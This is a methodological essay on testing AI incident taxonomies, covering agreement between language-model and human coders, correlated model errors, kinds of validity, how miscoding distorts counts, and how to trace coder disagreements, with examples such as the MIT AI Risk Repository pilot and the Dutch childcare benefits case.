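Agreement between models gives only limited information about the categories. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues had a panel of models apply automatically generated taxonomies to software engineering material. The models agreed more when a taxonomy's categories overlapped less, but the correlation was only 0.31, and the overlap scores also came from language models. Nakashima and colleagues warn that agreement can be high because coders keep choosing the same few labels, and therefore also report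 the share of labels used at least once.

### The MIT pilot

The MIT AI Risk Repository's June 2026 pilot measured both self-consistency and agreement with people. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the original reports on ten incidents. They classified each incident under five taxonomies, following the same instructions as the models and using no outside knowledge. They then discussed their differences and agreed on labels, which became the benchmark for eight models.

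The sample had one incident from each of the seven MIT domains, plus an extra one from each of the three most common domains. This table shows how the models did with the original prompt, compared with how well the two reviewers had agreed with each other:

| Taxonomy | Ratings | Models compared with the human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 (ten types of harm per incident) | Several did better, most clearly Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 |
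| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Much worse overall |
| MIT Causal Taxonomy | 30 (three facets per incident) | All eight did clearly better |
| MIT domain | 10 | Most were close, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did clearly better |
| MIT subdomain | 10 | Those that did worse were about one incident behind |

For the two taxonomies with ordered levels, the team used quadratic weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement between the reviewers was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act risk level, which runs from minimal to unacceptable.

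The kappa of 0.31 is low, but this may be partly because most types of harm are rare. The lowest severity level includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page. Most incidents involve only a few types of harm, so most of the 100 ratings were probably at that level, which tends to lower kappa.

When rating incidents by EU AI Act risk level, Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all scored below zero, which is worse than chance. Four negative scores suggest a real problem, though a single slightly negative score could easily be bad luck with only ten incidents. The MIT team thinks the models had trouble telling the risk level definitions apart. Across all models and prompts, 57% of the wrong ratings were too low and 43% were too high, so the models weren't simply more lenient than the reviewers.

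The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Mean self-consistency across the five taxonomies ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6. Yet Haiku was one of the three models that most clearly beat the human baseline on harm severity, so agreement with people and self-consistency can rank models quite differently. Haiku may, however, have been more consistent on severity than on the other taxonomies.

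Ten incidents are too few to tell most of these models apart. If a model matches the consensus on seven of ten domain labels, the 95% interval for its agreement rate runs from about 40% to 89%, so the team treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

### Why the human baseline is easy to beat

The pilot compared each model with the consensus but compared the reviewers with each other, which favours the models. Suppose each reviewer working alone labels 80% of incidents correctly, their mistakes are unrelated, and they always agree on the correct label after discussion. Each reviewer would match the consensus 80% of the time, but the two would match each other only about two thirds of the time. A model that matched the consensus 70% of the time would beat the human baseline despite being less accurate than either reviewer.

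Comparing each model with each reviewer's original answers would be fairer, and the team could do this without any new coding. Comparing the reviewers with the consensus would not be fairer, because they wrote the consensus.

Even a fair comparison wouldn't prove much when the human coders often disagree with each other. If two people often rate severity differently because the levels are vague, a model that disagrees with them equally often hasn't solved the problem. Its labels may be no worse than one person's, but another equally good coder would still rate many items differently.

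### Revising the prompt on the same ten incidents

After the poor results on the EU AI Act, the MIT team asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and to propose five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

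But the team tested the new prompts on the same ten incidents whose coding errors had led to them. A clarification might therefore address a peculiarity of one incident without improving the coding of the rest of the database. Choosing the best of several prompts also makes the result look better than it is. Suppose six prompts would each give the right level for 60% of all incidents. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the six will get about eight of ten test incidents right by luck.

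The clarifications may well help on new incidents, since clearer definitions often do, but the pilot can't show how much. The team says the result applies to "this pilot sample" and has promised a larger validation study, with a separate set of human-reviewed incidents for checking later versions.

That study hadn't appeared by early December 2026. In mid-November, the tracker's home page still said that a systematic validation study "has not yet been completed". By 4 December, the *Harm Taxonomy* page said that the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it listed the supporting article as forthcoming. The same page lists 13 types of harm, so the pilot didn't test the three newest: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

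The older evidence is also limited. In 2025, Mylius reported spot-checks suggesting that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. These differences were more common for qualitative harms than for countable ones. Meanwhile, the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used the tracker's output to report trends.

### Larger and fairer comparisons

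Mengesha and colleagues compared a model with each human rater separately, so their human and model figures are on the same scale. Their tool searches the AI Incident Database for incidents that match a "monitoring question", such as how many autonomous-vehicle incidents caused injury or property damage in a year. An incident counts only if the model decides that both its subject (was this an autonomous vehicle?) and its harmful event (was there injury or damage?) match the question.

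Three people rated a sample of incidents for the vehicle question, and four did so for a question about chatbots and self-harm. These are the mean kappas:

| | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: overall match | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Vehicles: subject | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles: harmful event | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Chatbots: overall match | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Chatbots: subject | 0.41 | 0.51 |
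| Chatbots: harmful event | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The model did better than people on the overall decision for both questions but worse on three of the four separate judgements. This is possible because the overall decision doesn't record the reason for rejecting an incident. The model was also instructed to answer "indeterminate" instead of "false" when in doubt. That could lower its agreement on the separate judgements without affecting the final count, since neither answer produces a match. But someone who wants to know why an incident didn't match has much less reason to trust the model than someone who only needs the overall decision.

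The sample was also very small. Three raters form only three pairs of people to compare. On the chatbot question, the model agreed perfectly with one of the four people, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that this person may have seen the model's labels. Without that pair, the model's mean falls from 0.81 to about 0.75. They tested only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in one run, and call the result a sanity check. For a stronger test, they recommend at least a second run, a second model and five raters per question.

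In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report better evidence from a related task. They used GPT-5.2 to find the 24 MIT subdomains in public documents from 200 large companies, then had people independently code 500 of the passages. Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and people, and 0.43 to 0.72 between people. The average Jaccard overlap for which risks it acknowledged was 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and people, and 0.48 to 0.64 between people.

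A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other by making fewer mistakes. If people are right 80% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the model will match a person more often than another person will. That may have happened here. However, companies often name a risk outright, while a news story describes an event, and the coder has to work out which risk it represents.

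*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement on actual incidents. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to code 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. On 100 incidents, agreement between the model and a human coder reached a kappa of 0.92. This is much higher than in the earlier studies, and suggests that a newer model with a detailed codebook can closely reproduce one person's coding.

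With only one human coder, though, there is no agreement between humans to use as a baseline, and another person might have interpreted the codebook differently. The 0.92 also pools several kinds of label, and agreement may be weaker on some of them. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 coded a tenth of the incidents, its kappa with Opus was 0.88 to 0.90 for the MIT subdomain, but only 0.66 to 0.84 for the organisation that had deployed the system.

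### Why models share errors

The two models Allmendinger and colleagues used come from the same developer, as do four of the eight models in the MIT pilot. Agreement between such models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately, because the models may have learned the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A tester who uses several leading models as coders therefore won't necessarily get independent opinions.

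Voting among models doesn't remove shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Lambros and Wilson treated agreement among their three OWASP classifiers as a sign of confidence, which is reasonable only if the models don't often make the same mistake.

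A tester can measure this directly on incidents with trusted human labels. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure based on this ratio:

Shared-error rate = incidents where both models give the same wrong label ÷ incidents where at least one model is wrong

Suppose two models are each wrong about 40 of 200 incidents. Both are wrong about 28 of the same incidents, and they give the same wrong label to 24 of those. At least one model is wrong about 40 + 40 − 28 = 52 incidents, so the shared-error rate is 24/52, or 46%. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be wrong about only eight incidents, and the rate would be at most 11%. Someone who checked only the incidents where these two models disagree would miss 24 of the first model's 40 errors.

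### Why a repeatable label can be wrong

Running one model several times helps only with errors that vary from run to run. If a model has a 70% chance of labelling an incident correctly on each independent run, a majority vote of three runs will be right about 78% of the time. But if it gets the same 30% of incidents wrong on every run, the vote will be right only 70% of the time.

A codebook can also cause repeatable errors. Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook defines "false or misleading information" as false content that misled someone "without a person intending to deceive". But a later rule assigns this category to a single political fake that spread with no actor identified. An unidentified person who makes a fake video of a politician often does intend to deceive. Every model that followed the rule would give the same label, which would often contradict the definition.

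Written explanations make some errors easier to find because a reader can compare them with the source. For example, the OECD monitor labels a story about mushroom-identification apps as a hazard, with the AI-generated explanation that someone could die from trusting an app but no harm has been reported. Allmendinger and colleagues discard any label whose supporting quotation doesn't appear in the source. This catches invented facts, but a model can still quote a report accurately and choose the wrong category.

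People who review existing labels instead of assigning their own may also accept too many, as may have happened with the Reddit posts. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort risks into the seven MIT domains. The model's labels agreed with people's on 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and with the MIT repository's manual labels 83% of the time. But when the team reviewed GPT-4o's labels for the whole catalogue, they judged fewer than 1% to be wrong.

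Rao and colleagues argue that many of the mismatches with the MIT repository weren't really errors, because the domains overlap. For example, the model classified the risk of people using a system for a purpose its creators never intended as malicious use, while the repository listed it under AI system safety. Their argument is plausible, but it implies a problem with the categories instead of the model. If both labels are acceptable, the number of risks in each domain depends partly on which person or model did the coding.

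### Running the test

1. Have at least three people label a fresh random sample, as in a test of human coders, before they see any model's answers.
2. Develop the prompt on other incidents, and test only the final version on this sample.
3. Run models from several developers, several times each, on the same reports that the people read.
4. Change the order of the categories between runs.
5. Compare each model with each person, and the people with each other, using the same measure.
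6. Calculate error rates for each category.

The human labels should stay unpublished until the test is over, because a model that saw them in training could repeat them without applying the codebook.

Reordering the categories shows whether their position in the list affects a model's coding. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options in multiple-choice questions and found that some errors followed the answer letter instead of the question. Most of this effect came from one very small model, so it may be minor in the models that databases use, but the check is easy to run. Ali also found that errors on different questions became linked when every question in a run used the same worked examples, so testers who include examples in their prompts should vary those too.

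Overall accuracy, like overall kappa, can hide poor performance on a single label. Suppose people agree that 40 of 300 incidents involve privacy, and a model labels 50 incidents "privacy", 30 of them correctly. The model misses 10 privacy incidents and wrongly labels 20 others, so it is right about privacy for 270 of the 300 incidents, or 90%. But it misses a quarter of the privacy incidents, and 40% of its privacy labels are wrong.

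The same problem affects models that decide which news stories to include. In a random sample of 2,000 AI-related reports for *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, only 193 were about specific incidents. A model that identified 90% of those and rejected 90% of the rest would keep about 174 incident reports and 181 others, so more than half of the resulting database would be irrelevant before anyone assigned categories.

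A test result applies only to the model, prompt and codebook tested. In 2025, Mylius's tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so its labels could have changed when the developer released a newer version. Mengesha and colleagues record the exact model for every run, which at least lets others trace such a change. After switching models, a database's maintainers should repeat the test and relabel older incidents, because a difference between the models could otherwise look like a trend in the incidents.

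Once a model is in use, people can spend most of their time on incidents where models or repeated runs give different answers. They should also code a random sample of the incidents where every run gave the same answer, because shared errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

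## Testing whether categories support correct conclusions

Suppose a codebook sorts incidents by the first letter of the company's name. Two coders would agree on every case, giving a kappa of 1. The categories are mutually exclusive, cover every company and follow one clear principle. But an engineer couldn't work out what to repair from knowing only that an incident is filed under M.

Coders can agree closely on which cases belong in a category and still miss some of them. *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*, a systematic review of injury codes in health records, covers two studies of transport and pedestrian injuries. Coders had a mean kappa of 0.93, which is close agreement, but sensitivity, the share of true cases that received the right code, averaged 74% and ranged from 33% to 96%. This can happen if, for example, the coders all rely on the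 same incomplete medical notes.

### Kinds of validity

Measurement researchers distinguish several kinds of validity. Content validity is the degree to which a definition covers every part of the concept. An arithmetic exam with only addition questions has low content validity, and so would a "privacy" category that included leaked data but not covert filming.

A category has construct validity if it captures what it is named for. CSET's form for AI incidents records how many people were injured, and according to the AI Incident Database, a lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury. The same field can therefore be valid for counting injured people but not for measuring how serious incidents are.

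Criterion validity is the degree to which labels match a trusted outside standard. For the label "physical injury", the standard might be hospital records. When the standard is a later event, researchers call this predictive validity. For example, if the label "lack of robustness" identifies unreliable systems, systems with that label should fail again more often than others over the next year.

Tests of validity can be too easy to pass. Convergent validity means that related measures correlate as theory predicts. *Systematic review on measurement properties of questionnaires assessing the neighbourhood environment* accepted it if at least one expected relationship was statistically significant. A researcher who tested 20 unrelated pairs at the usual 5% level would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one significant relationship. Testers should write down in advance which relationships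 they expect and how strong these should be.

### A scheme that failed against a criterion

Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*, tested a scheme for classifying what contributes to accidents on guided outdoor activities. It had 14 broad codes, divided into 107 specific ones. On two occasions, 11 people who work in the field coded a list of factors that the researchers had extracted from four incident reports. The researchers judged these codes against the ones the scheme's creators had chosen for the same factors.

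| Average agreement | Broad codes | Specific codes |
|---|---|---|
| Same person on both occasions | 83.6% | 74% |
| Different people | 68.8%, then 73.9% | 58.5%, then 64.1% |
| Practitioners with the creators | 73.9%, then 75.3% | 67.6%, then 70.8% |

Goode and colleagues found that individual practitioners were acceptably consistent with themselves on both the broad and the specific codes. Agreement between practitioners was poor for the specific codes and not consistently acceptable for the broad ones. Their agreement with the scheme's creators was acceptable for the broad codes but not consistently so for the specific ones. The researchers concluded that the scheme didn't yet meet the requirements for reliability and validity. If they had only asked each person to code twice, they would have missed these disagreements, because people can consistently apply interpretations that their colleagues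 don't share.

Even a perfect score against this criterion would show only that practitioners understood the codes as the creators intended, not that a factor such as poor supervision had contributed to an accident. Testing that would require a criterion from an investigation with evidence the creators didn't have. The practitioners also received a list of factors, and they would probably have agreed less if they had first had to find the factors in the reports themselves.

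### Four tests of a category

To test a category's content, the tester asks several experts who didn't write the taxonomy what the concept includes before showing them the definition. Suppose seven of eight privacy lawyers mention covert surveillance, but the definition covers only leaks and inferences. The designer should widen the definition or choose a narrower name.

The result depends on what the taxonomy is for. Mylius points out that the MIT Domain Taxonomy classifies types of risk but has no specific categories for physical harm, financial loss or property damage, which policymakers would probably want to evaluate. A product safety regulator might therefore consider the taxonomy incomplete even if it covered every type of risk.

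Another test is to classify the same incidents with two taxonomies meant to capture the same thing and check whether the results agree. The comparison requires a crosswalk, a table that maps one taxonomy's categories to the other's.

If the distinction between two categories is useful, their incidents should also differ in ways that neither definition mentions. The AI Incident Database's automatic classifier filed one incident involving police facial recognition and false arrests under "unequal performance across groups", and filed Incident 896, which also concerns police facial recognition, under "lack of capability or robustness". A tester can check, for example, whether organisations stopped using the system more often in one category than in the other.

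Suppose organisations withdrew the AI system in 30 of 60 incidents in one category and 12 of 60 in the other. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 46. This is good evidence that the categories separate different kinds of incident. If the shares were equal, the distinction wouldn't help predict withdrawals, though a civil rights lawyer might still need it.

The last test is whether a label predicts a remedy, a recurrence or the severity of the harm. The outcome has to come from information that coders didn't use to assign the label. CSET's form doesn't meet this condition for deaths, because coders may record deaths only if the harm is to physical health or safety. Every incident with a recorded death must therefore have that label, so the rule itself links the two.

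Severity ratings in the MIT AI Incident Tracker have a similar problem. Mylius's tool rates severity in a separate request, but it uses the harms that the model identified when assigning the risk labels. If the model wrongly recorded an injury in that earlier step, both the risk label and the severity rating may be wrong. Part of any link between risk domains and severity would then come from such shared errors.

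A tester could classify remedies using the response categories that Popchanovska and colleagues developed, but the person coding the response should work from later court records or company announcements, without seeing the original label. Recurrence is easier to keep separate from the labels, because the tester can freeze them, wait a year and count new incidents involving the same systems.

The first-letter taxonomy is a useful control. Its T category could predict injuries because it would include Tesla, whose incidents include road crashes. A tester should check that the real categories predict better than the letters do, then repeat the test on companies that weren't in the original data. "Loss of vehicle control" should still predict injuries at those companies, but there is no reason to expect that T would.

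### The crosswalk test

A crosswalk needs incidents that different coders have labelled under each taxonomy. The AI Incident Database has some of these, since it holds both CSET's human labels and the automatic MIT ones. The test has four steps:

1. Read the definitions and write down which categories should match.
2. Select the incidents with labels from both taxonomies.
3. Count how often the expected matches occur.
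4. Read the incidents where they don't.

The first step takes judgement. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes CSET's schema for the database as "fine-grained, yet not formal", so a computer can't derive the matches from logical definitions.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, which has labels from both taxonomies, illustrates the difficulty. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours of releasing it because it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets. CSET's "detrimental content" and MIT's "exposure to toxic content" both cover hate speech, so both would apply to Tay. CSET's field also covers misinformation and scam emails, which MIT puts in other subdomains, so a chatbot that invents a refund policy would fit CSET's field but not MIT's "exposure to toxic content".

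Nobody appears to have published a full crosswalk between the CSET and MIT labels. This invented table shows how one could work for discrimination. CSET's labels record whether anyone was treated differently because of a protected characteristic, while MIT has subdomains for unfair discrimination and for unequal performance across groups. The two sets of labels partly describe the same thing under different names.

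| | MIT: either discrimination subdomain | MIT: another subdomain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET: yes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| CSET: no | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The taxonomies agree on 170 of the 200 incidents, or 85%, and kappa is 0.63. One possible cause of the 30 mismatches is that MIT's main label includes only one subdomain, so a discriminatory failure of facial recognition may appear under "lack of capability or robustness". The AI Incident Database now lists additional subdomains for some incidents, and a tester should count those too. If 12 of the 20 incidents in the top right cell had discrimination as an additional subdomain, and no others did, agreement would rise to 91%.

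The 10 incidents with only the MIT label could reflect a difference in the rules. CSET tells annotators to answer "yes" only if there is clear evidence of discrimination, and never on expectation alone. MIT's definitions have no such requirement. Some mismatches will also be coding errors, so a poor result doesn't show whether either taxonomy is at fault.

A crosswalk can also show that two taxonomies use the same word for different things. CSET's "autonomy level" records how independently an AI system operates, but MIT's "loss of human agency and autonomy" concerns people's control over their own lives. The two also differ, more subtly, on "intentional". CSET's definition depends on whether the system was designed to do harm, and MIT's on whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. If a scammer uses ordinary voice-cloning software, the harm is intentional under MIT's definition,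 but a CSET coder could reasonably answer "no" because the software's makers didn't design it for fraud. Adding the two taxonomies' counts of intentional harm would therefore combine measurements of different things.

This kind of error may have affected a published comparison. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) found that "Autonomy" was their most common category of harm, and noted that an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues had found the same. Of the 178 harms that Li and colleagues put in this category, 108 were impersonation or identity theft, 69 were losses of copyright or similar rights, and only one was a loss of autonomy or agency. Velázquez and colleagues used a different taxonomy, with a category called "human autonomy and integrity". The two categories may overlap, but a shared word isn't enough to show that the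 studies found the same thing.

### How miscoding distorts counts

Even a well-defined category can support wrong conclusions if coders make mistakes. Suppose a database has 10,000 incidents and 5% of them, or 500, truly belong to a category. Coders catch 80% of these, which is 400. They also wrongly include 5% of the other 9,500, which is 475. The database then lists 875 incidents in the category:

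Recorded share = true share × share caught + (1 − true share) × share wrongly included

= 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%

Only 400 of the 875 labels (46%) are right. The coders missed a fifth of the true cases, but the count is still 75% too high because there were so many other incidents to mislabel. By contrast, the transport injury counts were probably too low where coders missed many true cases, since 96.5% of the assigned codes were right in the one study that measured this.

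Mistakes can also hide a trend. If the true share doubled from 5% to 10%, the recorded share would rise only from 8.75% to 12.5%, an increase of 43%. If the true share fell to zero, the recorded share would still be 5%.

Coding errors can also reverse rankings. Suppose a second category truly accounts for 8% of incidents, and coders catch 80% of its cases and wrongly include 1% of other incidents. Its recorded share is 7.3%, so it looks smaller than the first category although it is 60% larger.

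If the tester knows both error rates, a formula recovers the true share:

True share = (recorded share − share wrongly included) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly included)

= (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 5%

The result is sensitive to small errors in those rates. The estimate would be 6.3% if the tester thought coders wrongly included 4% of other incidents, and 3.7% if the tester thought they wrongly included 6%. The formula corrects only the total, so the tester still wouldn't know which 475 labels were wrong.

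Random labeling errors make a category look less predictive than it is. Suppose companies withdraw the product after 60% of the incidents that truly belong to the category and 20% of the others. If about 55% of the incidents with the label don't belong to the category, the withdrawal rate among labeled incidents would be only 38%. The rate among unlabeled incidents would be just over 20%, because few of them belong to the category. The measured gap would therefore be about 18 percentage points, although the true gap is 40.

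Coding mistakes that depend on the outcome can instead make the gap look larger than it is. This could happen if coders apply the label more readily when they read that a company withdrew its product. A strong association is therefore good evidence only if the coding didn't help create it.

### Linking failures to harms in 499 incidents

Li and colleagues coded 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by what went wrong, what harm resulted and who suffered it. Each incident could be assigned up to two harms and any number of failure modes. Two members of the team trained on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled all disagreements by discussion. Li and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed before discussion.

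The paper reports that 301 incidents, or 60%, involved failures in how people used the system. Malicious use accounted for 198 of these and was the failure mode that appeared most often with autonomy, political and economic, psychological, and financial harms.

These links are partly built into the definitions. The team defines malicious use as bad actors using generative AI to harm others, and its examples include fraud, defamation, disinformation and sexualising people without their consent. Fraud usually causes financial harm, and 46 of the 69 psychological harms in the study are sexualisation. A coder who recognised a fraud or a fake nude image would therefore have grounds to label it both as malicious use and as financial or psychological harm.

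The same applies to one of the study's main findings, that most harms fell on non-users and that these harms usually occurred alongside use-related failures. Malicious use means harming others, so its victims will nearly always be people other than the user. Most harms may well have fallen on non-users, but the link to malicious use adds little to that finding.

The coders also knew which failure had occurred when they chose the harm. If a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, they imagined the worst case. In one report, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and the coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that she suffered greatly. Someone who knew only what happened to the woman and the dog might have chosen a different harm.

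Some associations depend less on how the categories were defined. Hallucination was a common failure mode for systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common one for systems that produce images, audio or video. Neither definition mentions the type of output, which reports usually state. This pattern is probably the best evidence in the study that the failure labels capture a real difference, although it could partly reflect which incidents journalists find interesting.

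The link between hallucination and harm to human rights is also mostly free of circular definitions, but it is narrow. In all but one of the incidents with both labels, someone had presented false AI-generated information in court. The labels support the conclusion that made-up citations are a problem for courts, but not that hallucination threatens civil liberties in general.

Velázquez and colleagues had found that most incidents harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative AI and older systems. That is plausible, but the earlier study also used a different taxonomy and had language models do the coding. If one group of coders applied the same codebook to both sets of incidents, we could tell how much of the contrast was due to the technology.

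The published paper makes more cautious causal claims than the preprint. The preprint's abstract says that use-related issues caused most of the incidents, whereas the published abstract says only that most were "associated with" such failures. The published paper also describes the analysis as "strictly correlative". The team has released its coded data, so a researcher could remove the harms already listed in the definition of malicious use and see which links remain. For a stronger test, one group could code the failures from technical accounts while another coded the harms from victims' accounts.

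### Comparing model cards, research and incidents

Rao and colleagues used the MIT domains to compare what people worry about with what reportedly happens. They compared 37,401 mentions of risk from model cards, documents where developers describe a model and its limitations, with 967 risks from the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| MIT domain | Model cards | Research risks | Incidents |
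|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

They conclude that developers and researchers both have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is better for developers. GPT-4o labelled both the model cards and the incidents, so a change of coder can't explain why malicious use made up 4% of the labels in the model cards and 22% in the incidents. But vague wording might explain some of the gap. One model card lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", and a coder can't tell whether the developer had fraud in mind.

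People labelled the research risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents, so differences between the two sets may partly reflect who did the labelling. When Rao and colleagues had the model relabel the repository, it put 32 risks under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that the MIT team had placed in other domains. If that check covered all 967 risks, each group is about 3% of the total. Research and incidents differ by 5 percentage points for malicious use and 7 for misinformation, so the change of coder could account for a fair part of these gaps. The net effect may be smaller, because the model probably also moved some risks out of these domains. Rao and colleagues could check this by using the model's labels for all three sources.

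The shares also measure different things. A research paper usually lists fraud once, however often it happens, while the editors of a database add an entry for each new incident they accept. A low share in the repository therefore doesn't mean researchers overlooked the risk.

News reports aren't a neutral criterion either. Rao and colleagues describe researchers' greater attention to socioeconomic harms as forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. But when a risk makes up a larger share of reported incidents than of research, as malicious use does, they call the difference a blind spot. Both interpretations could be right, but the percentages alone aren't enough to establish either. A fairer test of foresight would check which kinds of incident after a certain date were described in risk documents written before it.

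## Finding the cause of a failed test and revising the taxonomy

When coders disagree too often, the tester should look for the cause before rewriting the categories. AIAAIC's volunteers used low alphas to find definitions that needed work, but a new definition won't help if the news story left out the facts or one coder ignored the instructions.

### Tracing a disagreement

The fault can lie in the report, the coder, the codebook or the category, and each has its own sign and remedy:

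| Source of the fault | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Coders can't point to a passage that supports their answer | Find a fuller source, or record "cannot tell" |
| Coder | One person disagrees with the others across many categories, or makes more mistakes late in a session | Training, shorter sessions or another coder |
| Codebook | Coders cite the same passage but apply different rules | Write a decision rule and add an example |
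| Category | Coders agree on the facts and the rules, and two labels still fit | Split, merge or turn the list into facets |

The tester can work through the disputed incidents in four steps, before the coders discuss them:

1. Ask each coder which harm event they labelled. If they labelled different events, their labels don't conflict.
2. Ask each coder to copy out the passage they relied on and name the rule they applied.
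3. Count the disputes by coder and by pair of categories.
4. Change only the suspected cause and have new coders try again. For example, if the news stories seem to be at fault, supply fuller sources and leave the codebook alone.

An early test of the outdoor-accident scheme showed most of these faults. In *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues asked 14 risk managers from outdoor-activity organisations to code ten accident reports using a prototype with 325 specific causes. One respondent blamed government and regulators for all ten accidents because the sector had no "enforceable standards", although the instructions were to use only what the reports stated. The same person made this error on every report, so it was mainly a coder fault. Fatigue may have contributed, since many respondents needed over an hour per report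 and the researchers had expected about 20 minutes.

The respondents also disagreed about whether misused equipment belonged under "Equipment" or "Participant". The researchers had meant "Equipment", and a sentence in the codebook could have made that clear. Other disagreements came from the categories themselves. Respondents coded a tired instructor as both "mental fatigue" and "fatigue", and one person gave "helmet not worn" four different codes.

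Training is a common remedy, but it doesn't always make coders agree. *Applying the behaviour change technique (BCT) taxonomy v1* (2014) evaluated workshops and tutorials that taught people to code methods for changing behaviour. Trainees moved closer to the experts' consensus, but their agreement with each other didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. The improvement after the workshops was fairly close to significant (p = 0.08), so training may still have helped a little.

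### Deciding what counts as one case

Step 1 is difficult because people can reasonably disagree about where an incident begins and ends. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes several kinds of hard cases.

Some incidents have no clear dates. A disinformation campaign may run for years, changing its methods and moving between countries. When there are enough reports about one fake, such as a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the editors can give it its own record. Otherwise they record the campaign as a whole, partly because journalists often merge the separate events into one story.

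Some AI systems fail repeatedly. The database has separate entries for several Tesla crashes, and a single entry for a US regulator's investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. To avoid listing many separate incidents for one faulty product, the editors have proposed recording repeats as "variants" of the first incident if they share its causes and systems and produce similar harms. But crash reports often lack the technical details an editor would need to tell whether two crashes share a cause.

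Harm to society is even harder to code. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election. It isn't clear that any individual viewer was harmed, though the effect on politics could be serious. The editors include such incidents but consider them perhaps the most difficult to analyse and compare. One coder might look for an injured person and record no harm, while another might record harm to democracy. To agree, the coders need a rule about whose harm counts, which clearer definitions of the harm types wouldn't provide.

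According to Sidhu and colleagues, the field's open problems include when an incident begins and ends, whether repeats count separately, and how to count harm spread across many people.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. Most were from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. An algorithm that treated a second nationality as a risk factor contributed to the scandal, as did human decisions. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes harsh rules, ruthless recovery of benefits and officials who failed to act on warnings. Even a missing signature could lead to an accusation.

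The AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* treats all of this as one incident. A coder could instead treat each family, each harm event or the algorithm as the unit, and the labels would change:

| Unit | Number of cases | A label that fits | What a coder could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole scandal | 1 | Unfair discrimination | How much each family lost |
| One family | About 26,000 | Financial loss | Discrimination, which may be visible only when comparing families |
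| One harm event, such as a child's removal into foster care | At least 26,000 | Harm to family life | The link to the algorithm, several decisions earlier |
| The algorithm | 1, or one per version | Unfair discrimination | The officials' decisions |

The figure of 26,000 families comes from one news story in the record, while another reports over 20,000 parents.

The cause can also change with the unit. Under the MIT Causal Taxonomy, someone coding the algorithm would probably choose "AI", and someone coding the whole scandal could defend "human". In a reliability study, the tester would count this as a disagreement about the entity facet and might rewrite a definition that both coders had applied correctly.

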